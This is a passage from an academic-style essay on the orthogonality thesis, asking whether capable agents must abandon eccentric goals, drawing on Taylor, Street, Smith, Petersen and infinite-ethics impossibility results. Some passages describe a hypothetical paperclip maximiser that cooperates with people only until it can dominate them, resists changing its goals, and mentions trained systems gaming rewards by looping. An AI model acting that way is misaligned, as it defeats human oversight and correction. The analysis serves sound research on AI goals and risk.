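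## Must a capable agent accept such symmetries?

An agent can know that two outcomes differ in only one respect and still care about that respect. Parfit's hedonist has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, but he still prefers agony on a Tuesday. Coherence alone wouldn't make an agent lose a preference like this one, but if Geraschenko's guess is right, understanding symmetry well enough would.

### Taylor's argument from symmetry

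Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, argued for something close to Geraschenko's guess in 2024. She starts from five claims that many people find odd:

- It is better for one person to be tortured than for an enormous number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye, because a utility function with the opposite ranking has terrible consequences elsewhere.
- People are much too cautious about bets.
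- Staying the same person doesn't depend on keeping the same atoms, because swapping them for others of the same kind leaves an identical arrangement.
- A perfect computer copy of a person would be conscious, because consciousness depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of.
- Anyone who accepts the premises of the Repugnant Conclusion has to accept the conclusion or give up a premise. (The conclusion is that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of very happy people.)

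Taylor doesn't defend these claims, but she says that people who have thought a lot about the issues accept such arguments more often than people who haven't. She infers that thinking leads people to notice more symmetries among the things they value, and to adjust their values to fit. A superintelligence would presumably notice many more.

Only the claims about atoms and computer copies concern symmetries in the sense of the last section. The others mostly concern conflicts among a person's own preferences. Suppose someone turns down a coin flip to lose $100 or win $110. If wealth makes no difference to how they feel about any bet, expected utility theory implies that they would also turn down a coin flip to lose $800 or win $1 billion. Few people want to be that cautious, so they have to change something, but the axioms don't determine what.

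Taylor's argument combines three claims: capable agents notice symmetries, they change their values to fit them, and this change isn't just a correction of their beliefs.

Almost everyone would agree that capable agents notice symmetries. An agent that had to learn separately how each carbon atom behaves would never learn chemistry.

The only evidence that agents also change their values is Taylor's impression of people, not a survey. People who like systematic arguments may be more likely both to think about torture and dust specks and to accept the arguments' conclusions. Someone who drops a preference because they can find no reason for it usually already wants their preferences to have reasons, and another kind of agent might not want this.

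Suppose two people learn that atoms of the same kind are interchangeable. One has always wanted to survive and thought this meant keeping the same atoms. She corrects that belief and still wants to survive. The other wanted to keep those particular atoms for their own sake. If he stops wanting this, his final goal has changed. Taylor finds it hard to see how the changes she describes could be explained as new beliefs combined with fixed values. That seems right for someone who gives up a premise of the Repugnant Conclusion, since they have learned only that their judgements conflict. But they never had a consistent ranking of populations, so we can learn little from this case about an agent that does.

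Taylor also claims only that intelligent agents tend to adjust their values. The weak form of the orthogonality thesis can still be true even if this is so, because it requires only that some possible agent doesn't adjust its values.

### An agent that asks only factual questions

Arbital's account of how such an agent might work starts from Hume's distinction between statements about what is and statements about what ought to be. We can find out whether the sun is shining without considering whether it would be good to go outside. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser only has to work out how many paperclips a policy would yield and which policies would yield a lot, and both are questions of fact.

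On this account, the paperclip maximiser never considers what anything is worth, so it has no rival theory of value. When it takes a person apart for their atoms, it hasn't concluded that human life is worth little. If it rewrites its own code, it asks how many paperclips the new code will yield, not whether the code is justified.

An agent that only wants to make paperclips uses a symmetry only if it bears on the number of paperclips. If two steel mills are interchangeable, the agent will use this fact when it plans production. If someone proves to it that paperclips matter no more than staples, it may follow every step of the proof. But the proof doesn't change which actions lead to more paperclips, so the agent will keep making them.

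A capable agent doesn't have to work like this. People don't, and an AI that acquires its goals through training may not have a separate part that counts paperclips. So agents might tend to adjust their values, as Taylor expects, even if an agent that never does is possible.

### Paperclips made on Tuesdays

We can test the claim on an agent whose goal clearly violates a symmetry. Its utility is the number of paperclips made on Tuesdays, and paperclips made on other days don't count.

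| Outcome | Paperclips made on Tuesdays | Paperclips made on other days | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 500 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

The agent prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. Its preferences are transitive because they follow the order of the numbers in the last column. If it also maximises expected utility when it faces uncertainty, it satisfies all four axioms.

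A money pump would have to lead the agent through a series of trades from A back to A with less money. Suppose the agent values money because money buys wire. Then it would be worse off at the end than at the start. But it accepts a trade only if the trade doesn't lower its expected utility, so no series of trades can leave it worse off. It will give up 1,000 Wednesday paperclips for one Tuesday paperclip because that gets it more of what it wants, though the trade looks foolish to us.

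The agent can spend the other six days of the week mining ore, building factories and drawing wire, so that it is ready to make paperclips on Tuesday. If local time counts, it will place its factories to use the 50 hours each week when it is Tuesday somewhere on Earth. All this takes as much skill in science and planning as ordinary paperclip maximising. The agent would also refuse to become an ordinary paperclip maximiser, because it would then use up wire on days other than Tuesday.

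An agent that wants Tuesday paperclips can accept the objection that the day makes no difference to a paperclip's shape, strength or usefulness. To show that the agent must change its goal, we would have to add a requirement that it be indifferent between days. The agent violates that requirement, but doing so doesn't reduce the number of Tuesday paperclips it gets.

An ordinary paperclip maximiser also has no further reason to prefer paperclips to staples. Requiring a further reason for every preference would rule out all final goals. So anyone who wants to exclude only the Tuesday goal has to explain why "because it's Tuesday" is a worse place to stop giving reasons than "because it's a paperclip".

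### Parfit's hedonist and Street's eccentrics

Parfit's own hedonist is less coherent than this agent. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) quotes the original passage, in which the man never cares about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, but throughout each Tuesday cares about his pain in the normal way. He therefore changes his mind when Tuesday arrives, which can lose him money. On Monday, he will pay a cent to move an operation from Wednesday, when it would hurt a little, to Tuesday, when it would be agony. On Tuesday, he will pay another cent to move it back, leaving him with his original appointment and two cents less.

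The philosopher Sharon Street imagined someone with these preferences, whom she calls Hortense. Hortense books painful surgery for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic, but she knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel. She therefore has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital, even though her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plan. Street describes her as at war with herself. Petersen adds that even Bostrom should call Hortense instrumentally irrational, because her final goals change twice a week and Bostrom thinks almost any agent has reason to keep its final goals from changing.

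Hortense's trouble comes from her changing attitude rather than from Tuesdays as such, since someone who switched back and forth between two sensible goals would have the same trouble. Street's 2009 article, which defends what she calls "ideally coherent eccentrics", therefore also describes a man whose attitude stays the same. Because of a strange evolutionary history, he changes psychologically every seven days. On Tuesdays he still feels pain, but he is as detached from it as a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. He plans accordingly, never regrets his plans, and doesn't seem obviously irrational.

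*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (Chappell 2009) objects that this man isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because his pain no longer bothered him. His preferences may therefore reflect how pain feels to him rather than what day it is. A purer example would be someone whose pain feels the same every day and who discounts it only because it falls on a Tuesday.

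Chappell offers both people a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday. A machine will inflict the suffering, and if they choose Tuesday, it will also make them believe that it is Wednesday. The purer agent chooses Tuesday. If Street's man chooses Wednesday, he did care about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, we lose the explanation that made him seem reasonable.

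This is a good objection to Street's example, but it doesn't show that the purer agent is incapable. He is the hedonistic counterpart of the agent that wants Tuesday paperclips. He knows how much the machine will hurt, and he never changes his mind. Chappell judges him irrational because the day of the week is no reason to prefer intense suffering to moderate suffering. That judgement may well be correct, but an agent can ignore it and still be an excellent planner.

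### Would ideal reasoners agree?

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) gave a reason to think that there would be no eccentrics if everyone reasoned well enough. Smith held that what we have reason to do depends on what we would want if our desires were immune to reasoned criticism. He claimed that all possible beings with such desires would want the same things. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he explains why he no longer thinks the argument for this claim works.

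According to the book, our desires escape criticism only if they are suitably general and form a unified, coherent set, and we know how to achieve what we want. Smith always accepted that people can meet these conditions and still want very different things. He expected agreement to come from moral argument. He thought that as people test their principles against their judgements about cases and revise both, their beliefs about what is worth wanting will converge, and their desires will follow.

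The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a serious problem for this, because where such a process ends depends on where it starts. Smith illustrates it with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Both are excellent reasoners, and each considers the other's premises carefully and finds grounds to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon with a theory based on what people could agree to. We can't call one set of premises mistaken without already knowing what is worth wanting, and we were supposed to learn that from the agreement of ideal reasoners. In 1994 Smith replied that reasoners who start from bad premises are guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance. He now concedes that he couldn't define these faults without assuming what he was trying to prove.

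Convergence therefore requires a premise about where reasoners start, as well as rules for how they proceed. A capable agent could start somewhere else. It could also have no beliefs about what is worth wanting, like Arbital's paperclip maximiser, and then moral argument would have nothing to revise.

The condition that desires should be general doesn't rule out the Tuesday goal, because coherence doesn't determine how general a desire has to be. Wanting paperclips is more general than wanting Tuesday paperclips, but wanting office supplies is more general still. Smith discussed Parfit's hedonist in 2009 and, as Petersen reports, concluded that there is no clear line between theories of rationality that only set standards for how we reason and theories that also set standards for what we want.

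### Reasons to be an agent

Some philosophers try to avoid the problem of starting points by looking at what it takes to be an agent. Enoch, in *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails*, describes constitutivism roughly as the idea that we can derive our reasons for action from abstract premises about action and agency. The best-known constitutivist is Christine Korsgaard, who builds on Immanuel Kant. On her view, an agent must be autonomous, which requires following Kant's categorical imperative to act only on principles that we could will everyone to follow.

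If Korsgaard is right and any intelligent being must be an agent in this sense, a superintelligence would have to be moral. The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied by describing a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. Like the tyrant in the last section, this Caligula can satisfy anonymity. To exclude him, Korsgaard needs a conception of agency that requires more than consistency and impartiality between people.

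Enoch raises an objection that applies even if we accept a more demanding conception of agency. He imagines a "shmagent", which is like an agent but lacks whatever aims agency supposedly requires, and asks what reason anyone has to be an agent instead. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* replies that constitutivists don't need to answer this, because they can derive reasons for action from the nature of agency whether or not there is any reason to be an agent.

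That may save constitutivism as a theory of reasons. But the orthogonality thesis is about what can exist, and a shmagent that plans well and makes paperclips would be the kind of system the thesis's defenders have in mind. Arbital similarly responds to definitions of intelligence that require reasonable goals by pointing out that a system able to build structures around stars to collect their energy is just as powerful whether or not we call it intelligent.

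### Helping and not interfering

Smith now defends a form of constitutivism himself. He starts from the idea that some kinds of thing have their own standard of success. A parasite lives off a host at the host's expense, so one that does this well is a good parasite. Agents form beliefs and act on them to satisfy their desires, so we can rank agents by how well they do this. An ideal agent does what it has most reason to do, and would still do so if its circumstances were different.

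An agent's success can be fragile because its future self may have different desires, as Hortense's does, and because other agents may get in its way. A follower of Hume can say that an ideal agent's desires happen to be in harmony over time. Other agents' desires may also happen to fit with its own, or it may be able to dominate them or be out of their reach. But all this could easily have been otherwise. Smith thinks ideal agents are more robust if they have two final desires. One is that everyone should be able to learn how to get what they want and to act on it. The other is not to interfere with anyone who does so, unless their success would mean interfering with others. An agent without these desires is open to criticism, and it can use self-control to act as they require.

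*The Ethics of Agency* (Smith, 2025) derives two moral principles from this kind of argument, which we have to weigh against each other. One resembles the principles of duty-based ethics, and the other the principle that we should bring about good consequences.

Smith's conclusion goes well beyond anonymity, because it excludes Caligula as well as favouritism. But his argument requires the premise that the best conception of an ideal agent is the one that makes its success most robust. The philosopher Michael Bukowski objects to Smith's premises, including the assumption that an ideal agent has whatever it needs to remain ideal, as far as that is under its control. *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* argues that Smith can answer these objections.

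Whoever is right about ideal agents, a powerful agent could lack the two desires. If Ann leaves Bob alone, Bob's success becomes more robust, but Ann's doesn't. Ann benefits only if Bob leaves her alone too, and Smith ensures this by supposing that ideal agents live among other ideal agents. A paperclip maximiser living among people can't count on them to leave it alone. It might cooperate with them while they can still thwart it, but it would do so for the sake of paperclips. If it becomes strong enough to dominate them, it no longer needs their restraint.

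Smith's ideal agent balances the two desires against whatever else it wants, which could include Tuesday paperclips. So the argument, if it works, rules out only agents that want nothing except Tuesday paperclips.

### Petersen's superethical machine

Petersen tries to derive ethics from coherence in a different way, using premises that he thinks Bostrom already accepts. He first observes that "maximise paperclips" isn't a complete goal. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or simulated ones, or whether paperclips still count if nobody is left to use them. Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so a superintelligence would have to learn what its goal is.

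This creates a dilemma, which Petersen traces to Hume. If the machine revises its goal to meet some further standard, that standard was already its real final goal. If it revises the goal without a standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen proposes overall coherence as the standard. The machine fills in the details of its goal so that they fit with one another and with its beliefs. For example, it can't coherently want to make paperclips out of a substance it thinks doesn't exist.

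From there he argues in four steps:

1. A coherent plan has to take account of the agent's future selves, as Hortense's failure shows.
2. Software can copy, split and redesign itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a separate successor with the same goal. Bostrom suggests grouping such systems into "teleological threads" according to their values.
3. The thread also runs backwards. The machine's designers aimed it at a goal, so their intentions help determine what its goal is. They presumably wanted paperclips that people could use.
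4. The designers' goals in turn have no sharp boundary with other people's. The machine therefore ends up looking for the most coherent combination of everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks that this plausibly is ethical reasoning.

The third step is the weakest. A paperclip maximiser has a reason to care what its successors want, because their goals affect how many paperclips there will be. Its designers' intentions don't affect this in the same way. It may study those intentions to predict what people will do, but it needn't adopt them. Petersen is in effect asking the machine to respect a symmetry between its past and its future, and coherence doesn't require that. The fourth step also has a gap. Even if no sharp line separates one person's goals from another's, some goals can still clearly belong to someone else, so it doesn't follow that the machine must give weight to them all.

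A machine could be highly capable without accepting either step. It could fill in the details of "paperclip" in many coherent ways. Petersen himself allows that a very simple goal, such as maximising the number of objects with an exactly specified alloy, size and shape, might escape the argument. He gives superintelligences about a 30% chance of automatically being ethical, and says that if simple goals are enough for superintelligence, "we would still be in serious trouble". In *Machines learning values* (2020), he still lists how a system could learn its final values as an unsolved problem.

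### Knowing what is right and caring about it

There is a more direct argument that a superintelligence would give up eccentric goals. People can reflect on and revise their goals, so something better than people at every kind of thinking should be able to as well. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, point out that even a person raised to count grains of sand could come to reject that goal. They see no reason why a generally intelligent machine should not have such thoughts.

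In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) agrees that the machine could reflect, but expects it to judge any alternative by the goal it already has. It would then normally refuse to change goals, just as Gandhi refuses the pill.

Häggström admits that this reasoning is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. It would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three are true. He also considers how an agent's final goal may change as the agent reflects, until it settles. The agent could settle on almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is true, but on only one if the three moral assumptions are true. Armstrong suggested to him that the truth might lie between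 these extremes. Taylor's argument, if it were right about all capable agents, would lead to such an intermediate result, because agents could settle on any goals that respect the symmetries they recognise, but no others.

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* discusses the assumption that moral knowledge compels action. The relevant philosophical view, moral internalism, holds in its strong form that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 41% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 65% accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths.

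Dung argues that even strong internalism wouldn't make a superintelligence moral. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give good advice but feel no pull to follow it. A strong internalist usually accepts that such a person could exist and denies only that the professor's moral judgements are sincere. Similarly, a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips hasn't made a genuine moral judgement by the internalist's standard, but it is no less able to predict and plan. It could understand a symmetry in the same way, knowing everything that follows from treating two people as interchangeable without wanting to treat them that way.

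According to Dung, undermining the orthogonality thesis would require showing that an agent can't have or learn certain abilities unless it has particular final goals. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other features of the world may depend on each other, and he points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If so, training would tend to produce both abilities together. But Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning isn't the same as having moral goals.

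Dung thinks current AI gives some evidence for the orthogonality thesis. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system to collect as much reward as possible, and they can do this for almost any reward rule. Systems trained to play video games have sometimes learned to score by moving in circles forever. If we identify a system's goal with its reward rule, skill and goal look independent in these cases. But video games test a narrow range of abilities, and Dung leaves open whether developers could train all of a superintelligence's abilities with such varied rewards.

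One exception he mentions is that rewards must not be too rare. A system rewarded only for paperclips made on Tuesdays might learn more slowly than one rewarded every day. Its developers could probably avoid this by making the weeks in its simulated training world very short.

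## Do infinite or unbounded stakes rule out some goals?

Geraschenko thought there might be theorems showing that great cognitive power restricts an agent's goals. The closest candidates are results about infinity. Some requirements can all be met when there are finitely many possible outcomes or people, but contradict each other when there are infinitely many. One such contradiction arises for an agent that wants paperclips without limit, and another for an agent that cares equally about infinitely many people.

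### The St Petersburg gamble

Suppose an agent's utility equals the number of paperclips, however large that number gets. Its utility function is then unbounded, meaning that for any number, some possible outcome has a higher utility. Someone offers this agent the St Petersburg gamble, an old puzzle about expected value. They toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and if the first heads comes on toss n, the agent gets 2^n paperclips. The agent has a 1/2 chance of 2 paperclips, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on.

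If the gamble yielded nothing after the first n tosses, its expected value would be n paperclips, because each toss adds one (1/2 × 2, then 1/4 × 4, and so on). The full gamble is better than every shortened version, so the agent prefers it to any finite number of paperclips. But the gamble always yields a finite number, so the agent values it more than any of its possible outcomes.

This lets a trader take advantage of the agent. Suppose the agent holds the gamble, and the coin lands heads on the fourth toss, for 16 paperclips. The trader offers it a fresh copy of the gamble in exchange for those 16 paperclips plus one more. The agent accepts, because a fresh copy minus one paperclip is still worth more to it than 16 paperclips. It would have accepted after any other result too, so it could foresee from the start that it would end up with a fresh copy minus one paperclip. But before the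 first toss, it already had an equally good gamble and hadn't given up a paperclip.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, give a version that works even against an agent with foresight. Lin values every dollar equally and holds a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble that pays in dollars. If she meets a certain seller, he will tell her what her ticket pays and then offer her a fresh one in exchange for her ticket and $100. Lin knows she will accept the offer whatever her ticket turns out to pay. For now, she thinks a fresh ticket minus $100 is worse than her own ticket minus $50, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting. She could have gone to the meeting, refused the offer and kept her ticket without paying anything.

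An agent with preferential gaps can protect itself just by remembering what it has turned down, but this isn't enough to protect Lin. To keep her ticket at the meeting, she would have to stick to a plan made in advance and refuse a trade she strictly prefers. Russell and Isaacs think an agent who does this has given up on being guided by decision theory, except when it first chooses the plan.

### Which axiom does the agent violate?

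The agent can satisfy all four axioms of expected utility theory, because they only restrict mixtures of finitely many lotteries. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that even if we know all of an agent's preferences over finite lotteries, these axioms don't determine its preferences over infinite ones.

Russell and Isaacs extend the independence axiom to fill this gap, and call the result Countable Independence. The axiom applies to two infinite lists of lotteries, X₁, X₂, ... and Y₁, Y₂, ..., in which each Y is at least as good as the corresponding X. If both lists are mixed using the same probabilities, the mixture of Ys must be at least as good as the mixture of Xs, and strictly better if some Y with positive probability is strictly better than its X.

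For the St Petersburg gamble, let the Xs be its possible payouts, and let every Y be the gamble itself. The agent prefers the gamble to each payout, so it must strictly prefer the mixture of Ys to the mixture of Xs. But both mixtures are just the original gamble, so the agent would have to prefer the gamble to itself.

Christiano proves a similar contradiction in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, without assuming that the agent has a utility function or that its preferences are complete or transitive. He needs an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. For the paperclip maximiser, we can use 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on:

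| Chance | Paperclips in the original gamble | What we replace them with |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | An even chance of 1 or none |
| 1/4 | 1 | An even chance of 3 or none |
| 1/8 | 3 | An even chance of 9 or none |
| 1/16 | 9 | An even chance of 27 or none |
| ... | ... | ... |

The agent prefers every replacement to the outcome it replaces. For example, it prefers an even chance of 3 paperclips or none to 1 for certain, because the expected number is 1.5. But after all the replacements, it has a 1/4 chance of 1 paperclip (half of the first row), a 1/8 chance of 3 (half of the second), and so on, which leaves a 1/2 chance of none. This is the same gamble it started with, even though it preferred every replacement.

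Goals that are unbounded in both directions, such as maximising happiness minus suffering, violate an even weaker principle. Suppose a gamble has a 1/2 chance of +1, a 1/4 chance of −3, a 1/8 chance of +9, a 1/16 chance of −27, and so on. If we pair the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair has a negative expected value, so the gamble seems worse than nothing. If we instead leave the first outcome on its own and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, every part has a positive expected value, so the same gamble seems better than nothing.

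### Infinitely many good bets

Vann McGee found a different problem for unbounded utility in *An airtight Dutch book* (1999). A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one, although together they guarantee a loss. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) presents McGee's bets as follows. Someone will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and the agent values every dollar equally.

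| | Tails on toss 1 | Tails on toss 2 | Tails on toss 3 | Tails on toss 4 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$3 | | | | $1.50 |
| Bet 2 | −$4 | +$9 | | | $0.25 |
| Bet 3 | | −$10 | +$21 | | $0.125 |
| Bet 4 | | | −$22 | +$45 | $0.0625 |

The series never ends, and each bet wins $1 less than the next one loses (bet 5 loses $46 if the first tails comes on toss 4). Bet 1 also loses $1 if the coin never lands tails. Every bet has a positive expected value, and these values add up to $2, but an agent that takes all the bets loses exactly $1 whatever happens.

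This works even if the agent's utility isn't proportional to money. *Trust in Bayes* points out that utility only has to grow without limit as the agent gets more of something, because we can then choose payouts that have the required utilities.

Arntzenius and his co-authors deny that such an agent must be irrational. They compare it to Eve, whom Satan offers an apple cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve can take any finite number of pieces and stay in Eden, but God will expel her if she takes infinitely many. Whatever else she takes, one more piece always leaves her better off, yet if she takes every piece for this reason, she is expelled. If she has to decide about all the pieces at once, she should judge the whole selection and take some large finite number. If she decides piece by piece, she needs to be able to bind herself to a plan, and in their view it is not irrational to lack that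 ability.

This is a good reply to McGee. An agent that can commit itself could take the first thousand bets and stop. No stopping point is best, but the same is true for someone who may choose any finite length of life. Russell and Isaacs point out that the reply doesn't work for Lin. She has only a few options, and one of them, going to the meeting and keeping her ticket, is better than what she does and no worse than any other. Someone could still excuse her by saying that each of her choices is rational when she makes it, but that would also excuse agents that violate the ordinary independence axiom.

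### An agent can still want ever more paperclips

Suppose a capable agent must satisfy Countable Independence. Its utility can't equal the number of paperclips if that number has no limit, but it could be n/(n + 1,000), where n is the number of paperclips. This utility rises with every extra paperclip and never reaches 1, so the agent still prefers more paperclips to fewer, and every St Petersburg gamble has a finite expected utility. Countable Independence has changed the agent's attitude to risk but not its ranking of outcomes.

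The relabelling proof also applies here, since Countable Independence doesn't mention any particular outcome. Russell and Isaacs show that, if an agent's preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy ordinary independence, Countable Independence requires only that the agent has no infinite series of options each at least twice as good as the last, compared with some fixed baseline. This permits some things to be infinitely better than others, if we drop the continuity axiom. It even permits a variant of Parfit's hedonist for whom each future Tuesday matters infinitely more than all later Tuesdays, but every future Monday matters infinitely more than any Tuesday.

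But bounded utility has a drawback. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 0.999. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and keeps making offers that multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks worth taking, but after 50,000 of them you have less than one chance in 10^21 of living another day.

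Beckstead and Thomas prove that we have only three options. We can be reckless, and give up any certain good for a chance, however tiny, of something large enough. We can be timid, and sometimes refuse to accept a slightly lower chance of a prize, however much larger the prize becomes. Or we can give up transitivity. If the devil offers paperclips instead of years, the agent with a utility of n/(n + 1,000) accepts six swaps, up to a million paperclips, and refuses the seventh. At that point, it wouldn't accept an extra risk of one in a thousand for any number of paperclips.

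Timid agents also have to care about things that seem irrelevant to their choices. Suppose this agent can have 1,000 paperclips for certain or a 40% chance of 10,000. If there are no other paperclips anywhere, it takes the 1,000, because their utility is 0.5 and the gamble's expected utility is about 0.36. But if a million paperclips already exist in a distant galaxy, it prefers the gamble, which adds about 4 millionths to its expected utility, while the certain option adds about 1 millionth. It would have to investigate that galaxy before deciding, even though it can't affect the paperclips there.

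In another of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, a utopia's historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. A timid planner might prefer a policy that helps a few people only if the theory is true to one that helps everyone alive if it is false, even though it is almost certainly false. If the world has always been good, even a benefit to everyone would add almost nothing to the total. McGee complained that someone with a bounded utility function would have to prefer a Snickers bar today to a thousand years of bliss that started late enough.

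These are serious objections to timidity as a theory of what is good, but much weaker reasons to think that a capable agent can't be timid, since the agent in our example predicts and plans perfectly well. Recklessness is more likely to be a practical handicap. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless agent will also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any guaranteed finite payoff. A machine that values paperclips without limit might therefore put all its resources into a remote possibility of making infinitely many and almost certainly end up with none, so the timid machine would probably make more.

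The observer's goal in the earlier four-person example can't be bounded like this. Anonymity and Harsanyi's premises required the observer to value every additional happy person equally, so if there is no limit to how many people might be happy, the observer's utility is unbounded. An agent therefore can't satisfy anonymity, Strong Pareto, the four axioms and Countable Independence all at once. The tyrant who wants as few happy people as possible has the same problem. Russell and Isaacs, who defend Countable Independence, find such conflicts with impartial concern for others especially troubling, but say they aren't sure what to conclude.

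### Could the agent reject the axiom?

An agent with unbounded utility could instead reject Countable Independence and keep the four ordinary axioms. The statistician Leonard Savage's axioms also imply bounded utility, and *Utility need not be bounded* similarly revises them to allow unbounded utility.

The agent would then need protection from gambles like the St Petersburg game. Several commenters on Christiano's essay suggest that unbounded utility is harmless if extremely good and bad outcomes are unlikely enough. If the chance of 2^n paperclips were 2/3^n instead of 1/2^n, for example, the expected number would be just 4. But nobody has shown that a reasonable agent's probabilities must fall so fast. A theory that predicts 10^100 paperclips takes only a few more symbols to write down than one that predicts 10, so an agent that judges theories by their simplicity won't find it vastly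 less likely. One commenter thinks that if an agent judges every computable theory this way, a computable utility function has a well-defined expected value only if it is bounded.

Christiano worries less about traders than about how the mere possibility of a St Petersburg gamble affects an agent's choices. No one could really deliver its payoffs, but an agent that thinks unbounded utilities are possible should still give some probability to facing such a gamble. This alone would make the expected utility of everything it does infinite, so it could no longer choose by comparing expected utilities. Christiano suggests that someone committed to unbounded utility should perhaps stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty altogether.

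The problem disappears if only finitely many outcomes are possible, because one of them must then have the highest utility. Another commenter notes that this is physically plausible, since the region we can affect may hold only a limited amount of information. Then even the agent whose utility is the number of paperclips has a bounded utility function. But the agent has to be certain of the limit, because the same gamble arises if it assigns any chance to unlimited paperclips.

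### Caring equally about infinitely many people

Impartial goals face a second problem, which doesn't involve probability. Suppose there is an endless row of people numbered ..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, ..., where everyone from person 0 onwards is happy and everyone before that is unhappy. If each person then gets the fortune of the next person in the row, person −1 becomes happy and nobody else's life changes.

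The change only rearranges fortunes among the same people, so anonymity requires an agent to be indifferent to it. But it makes person −1 better off and nobody worse off, so Strong Pareto requires the agent to prefer it. No agent can satisfy both. This conflict can't arise in a finite population, because rearranging fortunes there never changes how many people are happy.

This result excludes a goal because of its content. No agent can want everyone in the row to be better off while treating all rearrangements as equally good. The result still allows some agents that anonymity was supposed to exclude, such as one that cares only about person 7. The result doesn't favour benevolence over malevolence, because a tyrant who wants each person to be worse off faces the same contradiction. So does a machine that wants a paperclip in every one of infinitely many boxes and considers the boxes interchangeable.

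### Allowing only finite rearrangements

We can avoid the contradiction by requiring indifference only to rearrangements that move finitely many people. The shift along the row moves everyone, so this requirement doesn't cover it. Economists have studied this weaker requirement, called finite anonymity, in models with infinitely many generations. They usually assume that each generation's utility is bounded, as *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* notes, so any difficulties here don't come from unbounded utility.

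Finite anonymity and Strong Pareto are consistent, but Basu and Mitra (2003) proved in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity* that no utility function satisfies both, not even a discontinuous one. Economists already knew this for continuous functions.

We can prove it for generations that are each either happy or unhappy. Suppose there were such a function W.

1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, and assign the first fraction to the first generation, the second to the second, and so on.
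2. For each real number x between 0 and 1, let S(x) be the future in which a generation is happy exactly when its fraction is less than x. Let S⁺(x) be the same future with one more happy generation. By Strong Pareto, W gives S⁺(x) a higher number than S(x), which leaves an interval between the two numbers.
3. Take any y greater than x. Infinitely many fractions lie between x and y, so S(y) contains all the happy generations of S(x) and infinitely many others. In S⁺(x), we can swap the extra happy generation with one of those others, if it isn't one already, and finite anonymity says that this doesn't change the value. S(y) is then better for some generations and worse for none, so W gives S(y) a higher number than S⁺(x).
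4. The intervals for different values of x therefore never overlap. Each contains a fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as real numbers between 0 and 1. But there are more real numbers than fractions, as Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century.

An agent could still rank the futures without giving them numbers. The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete and transitive ranking satisfies both finite anonymity and Strong Pareto. We can start with the comparisons that these two requirements settle, then extend them to all remaining pairs without creating a cycle. But the proof relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume infinitely many arbitrary choices without giving a rule for making them, so we can't use the proof to find the ranking.

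Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, argues that the ideal of equal regard for all generations is hard to put into practice. He shows that the axioms used in almost all of formal economics can neither prove nor disprove that a ranking with this property exists, and that even if one exists, nobody can explicitly describe it. Luc Lauwers reached a similar conclusion using a different method. In a correction to Zame's paper, Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample to its first theorem, but they report that the remaining results, which form the core of the paper, still hold.

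### What can an agent compute?

A computer program is an explicit description, so no program can contain a ranking of this kind. This comes close to what Geraschenko had in mind. The preferences are consistent, and a mathematician can prove they exist, but no agent that has to compute its goal could have them.

The result applies only to an agent that must rank every infinite future, however irregular. Suppose an agent considers only futures that eventually repeat, such as one in which every third generation is happy. It can first compare average happiness per generation. If the averages are equal, it can add up happiness generation by generation and check which future's running total is ahead on average. This rule is complete and transitive, it satisfies finite anonymity and Strong Pareto, and a short program can carry it out.

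For futures in general, an agent has to give up one of the requirements. It can give up finite anonymity and discount the future. With a weight of 0.9 per generation, everything after the first hundred generations counts for less than 0.0003 of one happy generation today, so the agent can calculate totals as precisely as it needs. But it then prefers a happy first generation to a happy second one, so it no longer cares equally about everyone.

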